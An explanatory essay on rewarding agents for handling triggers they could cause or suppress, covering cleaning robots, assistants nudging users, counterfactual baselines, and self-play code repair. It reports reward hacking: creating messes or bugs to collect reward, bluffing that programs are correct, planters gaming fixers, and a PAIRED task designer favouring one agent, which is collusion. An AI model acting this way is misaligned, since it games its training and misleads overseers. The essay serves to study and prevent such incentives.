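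The same reward goes wrong when the event is a request. If each call reduces a helper's reward by 3 and the helper can unplug the telephone without penalty, unplugging it avoids an average loss of about 0.27 per step. If each call increases its reward by 7 and it can provoke calls without penalty, it provokes as many as it can answer. The designer has to discourage both blocking and provoking calls.

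If suppressing and soliciting requests both carry a penalty for the helper, the designer has some room for error in setting N. In the model, with p = 0.1 and a penalty of 1 for either action, the helper leaves requests alone as long as N is between −11 and 1.22, so the designer should aim somewhat below zero. When requests arrive on nine steps out of ten, the range is −2.11 to 19, and it is safer to aim above zero. In general, it is safer to reward the helper slightly too little for handling rare requests and slightly too much for handling common ones.

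Inspections backed by penalties can further discourage the helper from unplugging the telephone or provoking calls. At N = −3, if an inspector checks the telephone on one step in a hundred, the penalty must be about 28 to make unplugging it unprofitable. Deterring provoked calls takes a larger penalty. At N = 7, it must be more than 570 if the inspector looks into one call in a hundred and can always tell whether the helper provoked it.

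People sometimes disagree about which kind of trigger they are dealing with. Soares and colleagues forbid an agent to cause its own shutdown. Thorstad drops that condition because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) goes further and defends building agents whose goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press its own button if it could reach it, and its developers would learn that it had escaped their control. The paper also argues that the risk of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious.

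For a nurse, the best reward would depend on how patients feel rather than how often they ring. A nurse who unplugged the call button would then lose reward by leaving patients in pain, and one who provoked needless calls would gain nothing. But hospitals install call buttons because staff can't see from the corridor who is in pain, and patients would hardly need to ring if the designer could measure their pain directly.

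## Can an agent be paid only for triggers it did not cause?

A hospital that can't measure pain directly has to judge its nurses partly by the calls they answer. It could give nurses credit only for answering calls they did nothing to cause, or only for answering test calls made by someone else.

A designer can decide whether an agent caused a trigger by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a baseline policy, meaning a default way of acting such as doing nothing. The agent gets the reward only if the trigger would also have occurred under the baseline.

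For the cleaning robot, the obvious baseline is waiting. Suppose the designer knows, for each step, whether a mess would have appeared if the robot had waited. The table shows the robot's average reward per step under three rules. As before, a natural mess appears with probability 0.1, cleaning takes an effort of 2, each mess carries a penalty of 1, and a spill reduces the reward by 1. Locking the paint cupboard does not reduce the reward.

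| The robot earns 10 for | Lock | Wait | Fill buckets to the brim | Spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every mess it cleans | 0 | 0.64 | 1.17 | 3 |
| each mess it cleans that would have appeared anyway | 0 | 0.64 | 0.33 | −1.5 |
| the same, and each such mess it prevents | 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | −1.5 |

Under the second rule, only one spill in ten falls on a step when a mess would have appeared anyway. The robot therefore gains 1 on average from a mess it spills and loses 4. It also stops gaining from carelessness, which a fixed penalty for spilling did not achieve. But the robot still leaves the cupboard unlocked, because it earns nothing for a mess that never appears. The third rule corrects this but gives the robot a reason to balance a pot of paint over a door, since it could collect 10 for catching it.

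The designer needs to know only how likely a mess is with and without full buckets, not which individual messes were natural. If full buckets double the chance of a mess, half the messes would have appeared anyway, and a reward of 5 for each mess has the same average effect as a reward of 10 for each in that half.

A robot that gets no reward for cleaning up its own spills also needs another reason to clean them up. Here, that reason is the penalty for dirt. Without the penalty, the robot would clean up only natural messes.

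### Doing nothing as the baseline

Researchers use the same comparison to discourage side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) give an agent extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. An agent that breaks a vase loses some of this reward, because nobody can put flowers in the vase later.

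On its own, the extra reward encourages meddling. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person who will eat it. Eaten sushi is no use for any future task, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by imagining a second copy of the agent that has done nothing since the start. The agent's credit for a future task is based on whichever of the two would take longer to finish it. If the agent needs three steps and the idle copy needs five, the task counts as taking five. The idle copy lets the sushi be eaten and can never finish a task that needs it, so the agent gains nothing by saving the sushi.

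When a neural network estimated the extra reward, the agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The baseline did not change how well the agent avoided side effects in four other tests.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. In worlds with them, the same chance events must happen in both copies. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not intervene when the visitor would knock it over, and should not break it otherwise, but an average over both cases doesn't distinguish them. A simulator can replay the same random numbers for both copies, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator. The cleaning robot's designer has an easier problem, because scaling the reward by probabilities is enough to stop the robot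 from gaining by causing a spill.

However, doing nothing is a bad baseline for a cleaner if the comparison runs from the start of the shift. Nobody cleans in the imagined world, so the floor stays dirty after the first natural mess, which arrives after ten steps on average. If the designer checks only whether the floor would have been dirty anyway, every later spill qualifies for the full reward. If the designer checks whether a new mess would have arrived anyway, cleaning up later natural messes earns no reward, because in the two-state model a new mess can't arrive on the imagined floor while it is already dirty.

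A version of the belt test has a similar flaw. The agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. An intact vase is a deviation from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. If a second rescue also earned the reward, the comparison with inaction would not count against putting the vase back to rescue it again, since the vase would have been in danger anyway.

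Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) suggests two fixes in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. The designer can reward every state in which the vase is intact, much as the cleaning robot's designer could reward a clean floor. Or the designer can restart the comparison from the current state whenever the agent collects a reward. For the cleaning robot, the imagined floor then resets to clean after each rewarded clean-up, and cleaning up a spill earns another reward only if a mess would have appeared naturally since then. The robot could still lock away the paint, wait until a mess would almost certainly have appeared, and scatter crumbs instead.

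### A cup near the edge

Suppose the robot puts a cup of coffee near the edge of a table, and a cat later knocks it off. A designer might compare each step with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing on that step alone. The cup was already near the edge when the cat knocked it, so doing nothing on that step would have led to the same puddle. The puddle therefore counts as natural, and the robot earns 10 for mopping it up. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with a vase that an agent drops from a tall building. By the time the vase lands, a broken vase is the default outcome.

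One remedy is to simulate what would happen if the robot did nothing more after putting the cup down, and to penalize it at that moment for any extra mess the simulation predicts. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that the simulation has to run long enough to catch delayed effects. If the cat knocks the cup off with probability 0.05 per step, a ten-step simulation gives a 40% chance of a puddle and a penalty of 4. The puddle will eventually bring the robot a net reward of 7, so it still gains 3 by leaving the cup there. A 50-step simulation gives a 92% chance and a penalty of 9.2, which is enough to deter it.

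Even with a perfect forecast, an agent may have no reason to undo a danger it has created. Krakovna and colleagues consider an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the forecast penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. The robot with the cup has an even worse incentive, because after receiving the penalty it would give up a net reward of 7 by moving the cup to safety.

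Comparing the outcome with a world in which the robot never touched the cup gives the right result in both cases. The coffee would have stayed in the kitchen, so the robot earns no reward for the puddle and does well to move the cup before the cat comes. The comparison must therefore start no later than the careless act if the designer wants to hold an agent responsible for old carelessness, but it must restart now and then to recognise new natural messes.

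### A leak left unrepaired

If a tap was dripping before the robot arrived, the puddles count as natural under every version of the inaction baseline. Suppose the tap makes one puddle every ten steps, and turning it off takes an effort of 5. Over 100 steps, the robot nets 70 if it leaves the tap dripping and mops up the puddles, but loses 5 if it turns off the tap at the start.

This follows from the baseline's purpose. When a commenter asked Vika whether a baseline should distinguish letting somebody die from other outcomes of doing nothing, she replied that it describes what happens by default, not what should happen. In her view, a death that would have happened without the agent isn't part of the agent's impact. That is a reasonable way to measure side effects but a poor way to reward a caretaker, whose job includes repairs.

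The designer could choose a more demanding baseline, such as a careful robot that turns off any dripping tap it sees. The puddles would not have appeared under that policy, so the real robot earns nothing for them and loses 3 on each in effort and penalties. It would lose 30 by leaving the tap on and 5 by turning it off, so it turns the tap off. Courts judge negligence similarly, by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done.

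Somebody then has to specify what a careful robot does in every situation, which an inaction baseline was supposed to make unnecessary. Another commenter on Vika's post suggests training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens. This would save some of the work, but if the policy were trained on careless cleaners, the robot would be judged against careless behavior.

The designer can't avoid the choice by paying only for triggers that would have occurred whatever the robot did. In the two-state model, the robot could have prevented any mess by guarding the floor, so no mess would qualify.

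### A user nudged into asking

The same comparison applies to requests. Suppose 10 out of 100 users would ask an assistant for help with their taxes without prompting, and 40 would ask if the assistant ended its answers by offering that help. The company can estimate these figures by leaving the offer out for a random group of users. The company can then give the assistant a quarter of the usual reward for each request. The assistant receives the same total reward as it would without the offer, but has to answer four times as many requests.

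This removes the reward for pestering people, but also the reward for telling them about something they need. Some of the 30 extra users may have been about to miss a deadline. Similarly, a nurse who asks a silent patient about pain causes the request that follows, and the hospital should want nurses to do this. To judge whether a request was worth causing, the designer needs evidence about the need behind it, for instance from an expert who examines a sample of the extra requests.

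### Reporting a mess, or reporting none

Now suppose the robot only reports messes and earns a reward for each report. The designer has to check whether the mess would have existed without the robot, not whether it would have been recorded. If the designer compared records, the robot would earn nothing for reporting a mess that everyone else had missed, because without the robot there would be no record of it.

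A robot rewarded for reporting messes can also report ones that don't exist. A penalty for false alarms discourages this. If a true report earns 10 and a false one loses 10, the robot can expect to gain from a report only if it thinks a mess is more likely than not. But the penalty doesn't discourage the robot from spilling something and reporting it, because that report is true.

Rewarding a robot for correctly reporting a clean floor discourages it from spilling things on purpose, just as rewarding honest reports of good and bad conduct equally removes the reason to misbehave in order to confess. If the robot earns r for a confirmed mess and b for a confirmed clean floor, a deliberate spill gains it only r − b, minus whatever it loses by making the spill.

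*PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains an assistant that sees a photo, can look up facts about the people in it, and gives advice, sometimes about a danger such as a collapsed person. As part of its reward, the assistant earns 0.1 for looking up facts when it needs them or for answering directly when it doesn't, so a correct decision is worth the same for either kind of question. It loses 0.2 for skipping a necessary look-up and 0.1 for making an unnecessary one. It also earns credit for saying that it lacks a necessary fact, and loses 0.15 if it says so needlessly.

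The reward for dealing with danger is less even:

| Response to a dangerous scene | Reward |
|---|---|
| suitable action for this scene | +0.06, plus possible bonuses |
| only generic advice | −0.03 |
| no mention of the danger | −0.08 |
| harmful advice | a further −0.15 |

On safe requests, the assistant loses reward if it calls the scene unsafe or gives an unsupported warning. Leaving aside bonuses and harmful advice, it gets more reward on average when there is a danger than when there isn't, provided it responds suitably more than a third of the time and gives generic advice otherwise. If it ignores the danger whenever it fails, that threshold rises to about 57%. The assistant can't act on this incentive because users supply the photos, but a household robot with the same reward could.

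Penalties for false alarms don't ensure that the response fits the event. After the first phase of training, the assistant told people to stay still in 20.5% of the dangerous scenes that didn't call for it, up from 1.8% before training. A second phase that penalised stock phrases reduced this to 6.8%. Oh and colleagues also tested the assistant on harmless photos with the same personal facts attached, which shows whether it reacts to the danger or just to a medical condition in its notes.

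### When nobody can confirm that nothing is wrong

Confirming a problem is often easier than confirming its absence. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) train models to judge whether a short program is correct. A model can call the program buggy and give a failing input, which a checker can test. It can also call the program correct, which their reward accepts without a check.

| Program | Model answers "correct" | Model answers "buggy" and gives an input |
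|---|---|---|
| has a bug | b | r if the program fails on that input, otherwise 0 |
| has no bug | b | 0 |

The reward b is meant for a model that has looked for a bug and found none, but a model that never looked gets it too. Suppose the model's proposed inputs expose a real bug with probability p. On a buggy program, looking earns pr on average and bluffing earns b, so the model should look only when pr is greater than b. The results matched this prediction fairly well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, programs and school mathematics, and no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 also stayed honest, because training improved the model's proposed inputs before it gave up looking.

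Raising r much further led to false alarms. When pr was three times b, two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. They lost b each time they called a correct program buggy, so the reward for those programs can't explain the false alarms. Training a model to answer "buggy" more often on buggy programs also made it more likely to give that answer on correct ones. When pr was twice b, the models judged correct programs about as well as they had before training.

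These models received finished programs and couldn't plant bugs. If they could, the reward that keeps them honest would also give them a reason to plant bugs. A model can always expose a bug it has planted, so planting one gains it r − b − c, where c is what it loses by planting. To rule this out, r must be below b + c. To make the model look for natural bugs, r must be above b/p. One of the code models started with p = 0.735. With b = 1, r must exceed 1.36, so a reward can satisfy both conditions only if c exceeds 0.36. This minimum for c rises as natural bugs become harder to expose.

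### Letting somebody else make the mess

If the designer arranges the triggers, nobody has to work out who caused them. People who test cyber-physical systems, such as computer-controlled cars and medical devices, routinely arrange triggers themselves. No algorithm can verify every possible behaviour of such systems in general, so testers gain confidence by trying to make a system fail. A run without a request passes vacuously because it contains nothing to respond to, so Dokhanchi and colleagues don't consider it a useful test.

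Their example is a rule that any request in the first 5 seconds must get an acknowledgement within 10 seconds. A request at second 7 doesn't test this rule, so the tester has to know when a request counts. Their method calculates that period by adding up the time limits in the formula. It then checks each simulated run for a request in that period and reports the runs that have none, so that the tester can avoid such runs in later tests. The tester chooses the inputs, and the system under test gets no reward for receiving a request.

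A designer can base a reward on the same separation. Suppose a person scatters dirt on a random schedule as a test, keeps a list of these tests, and makes them half of all messes. The robot can't tell a test from a natural mess. It earns 20 for cleaning each test mess and nothing for any other, so it still earns an average of 10 per mess. Its own spills aren't on the list, so it earns nothing for cleaning them.

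Unlike the simple baseline rule, this arrangement also gives the robot a reason to lock the paint cupboard. The robot loses 3 in effort and penalties for each natural mess, and locking the cupboard prevents those messes while still letting the person scatter dirt. For requests, the tester should instead use the same route as everyone else. If test calls come through the ordinary telephone line, a helper who unplugs it to avoid real calls also loses the test calls.

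The robot must not be able to recognise the tests, or it will clean the test messes and neglect the rest. Scripted requests are especially easy to recognise if they repeat the same few phrases. The schedule also shouldn't depend on how well the robot does, because if the tester brings more dirt after a bad week, the robot has a reason to do badly.

### One model that plants bugs and fixes them

A person can supply only so many tests, so researchers have begun to train models to supply them. In self-play, one role sets problems for another and both improve. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one 32-billion-parameter language model for both roles. In the first role, the model explores a real software project, plants a bug and removes the tests that would reveal it. In the second, it receives the damaged project and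 the removed tests, and tries to repair the code.

Automatic checks reject a planted bug unless it makes working tests fail and every file it changes contributes to the failure. The fixer then makes several attempts, usually eight. Each attempt earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is the share of successful attempts, the planter earns

- −1 if the bug fails the checks,
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
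- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

| Successful attempts out of 8 | Planter's reward | Fixer's average reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 1 | 0.775 | −0.75 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | −0.575 | 0.75 | 0.175 |
| 8 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The planter does best when exactly one attempt succeeds, but a bug that hard often defeats all eight. Its expected reward is therefore highest for bugs that the fixer repairs about a quarter of the time. (Wei and colleagues put the best rate at around 0.2.)

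This training raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It consistently outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on problems that people had written or selected. Training only the planter made the model worse at repairs, and training only the fixer on bugs from earlier runs helped less than training both.

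Wei and colleagues got almost as good results when they replaced the reward for difficulty with a simpler one, giving the planter 1 for any valid bug and −1 for any other. They suspect that the planter can learn too little about what makes a bug hard from a single success rate based on a few attempts. The instructions mattered more. When simply asked to introduce bugs, the planter made trivial one-line changes, but telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past improvements gave the fixer more to learn from.

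### What stops the two roles from helping each other?

The last column of the table shows why the roles need separate rewards. If the planter and the fixer both earned the sum of the two rewards, they would earn the most from bugs so easy that every attempt succeeds. Because each role learns only from its own reward, the planter learns to make bugs that few attempts fix, while the fixer still learns to succeed as often as it can. Methods that reward a model for correcting its mistakes rely on the same separation when they prevent the reward for a correction from reinforcing the original error.

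The planter and the fixer can share an interest even when their rewards are opposed. Suppose a bug is so obscure that all eight of the fixer's attempts fail. If the planter adds a hint that lets two of them succeed, its reward rises from −0.8 to 0.55, and the fixer's average rises from −1 to −0.5. Both gain, although the fixer has learned to read hints instead of code. Sharing one model could make this easier, since the fixer may well recognise whatever the planter treats as a hint. Wei and colleagues instruct the planter not to leave hints, and they erase the project's version history so that the fixer can't look up the original code. They don't report any such signalling.

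They do analyse how a clever planter could earn its best reward whatever the fixer learned. It could write a test that passes at random with the ideal probability. If the designers required tests to give the same result every time, it could derive a random-looking number from the text of the fixer's solution and use that instead. If the designers didn't let it change the tests, it could hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so thoroughly that nobody could find it.

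A planter with less freedom could settle on one narrow kind of problem and adjust its length. If the fixer struggles with long multiplication, for example, the planter can keep adding digits so that the fixer never masters it, without having to find a new kind of problem. In each of these cases, the planter creates triggers to earn reward, and the fixer learns little from them.

These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues think a planter that doesn't understand its situation may never find them. They advise basing the bugs on a wide range of real projects, keeping the planter close to its original instructions, and stopping self-play before it reaches such strategies. This gives up some of the usual benefit of self-play, which is that more training keeps producing a stronger player.

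An experiment with PAIRED, a method that trains three agents, produced something closer to collusion. One agent designs tasks, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, attempt them. The designer and the antagonist both get more reward when the antagonist outscores the protagonist, while the protagonist tries to close the gap. This is meant to produce tasks that are hard but possible, since both agents would fail an impossible task and there would be no gap.

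Dharna and colleagues report that the developers of PAIRED applied it to simulated robots, with a task designer that could change the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot was moving. The designer appeared to distinguish between the two agents, making the task harder for the protagonist and easier for the antagonist. The gap between their performance widened and the training failed. The developers never fully established how the designer told the agents apart. It may have relied on their tendency to move into different positions, and the antagonist may have learned to return to positions that identified it.

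The antagonist was supposed to show that the protagonist's task was possible, but the two agents were no longer doing the same task. The task designer could not have favoured either agent if it had been required to fix the forces before they started and apply the same ones to both. Using separate models for the designer and the antagonist didn't prevent the problem, because both earned their reward from the same gap.

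### From planted bugs to real ones

A planter and a fixer can also drift away from useful problems without helping each other. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) let a model freely edit short Python programs to create bugs. The planter earns 1 if the fixer's success rate over four attempts falls within a middle range, loses a fixed amount if all or none succeed, and earns 0 at other rates. It earns −1 for an invalid bug. The fixer earns 1 for each repair that passes the tests.

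Both roles improved at their own game, but the fixer's performance on realistic bugs improved early in training and later got worse, most of all on bugs that people had written or edited. The tests could confirm that a planted bug broke the program, but not that anyone would make that mistake.

Choi and colleagues used 900 reference bugs to anchor the training, some from people and some from ordinary mistakes by language models. The planter received slightly more reward for bugs that resembled them, and the fixer was trained on some of them directly. The untrained model repaired 25.8% of the test bugs on average.

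| Source of the bug | Repaired after plain self-play | Repaired after anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|
| people | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| people editing a model's faulty code | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| a weaker language model | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| a stronger language model | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Most of the gain came on the language models' mistakes. On bugs written by people, the difference was fewer than two of the 127 test problems. Practising on the reference bugs and rewarding resemblance worked much better together than separately. Practising without rewarding resemblance raised the average only to 29.5%, and rewarding resemblance without the practice raised it to 30.9%.

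Wei and colleagues found better transfer without a reference set. Their fixer saw no written bug descriptions in training, yet it got better at fixing real problems described in ordinary language. Their planter worked on whole projects and often removed code or restored old versions of it, which may have made its bugs more like real ones. The two studies also used different models and tests, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

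The choice of reference bugs affects what the fixer learns. When Choi and colleagues used only bugs written by people, the repair rate for such bugs rose to 67.5%, but the rate for the language models' mistakes fell to about 11%. A designer who knows which triggers the agent will meet can choose the examples accordingly. As few as 50 reference bugs improved the results, which is encouraging for events such as fires and leaks, where a designer may have only a handful of real cases to copy.
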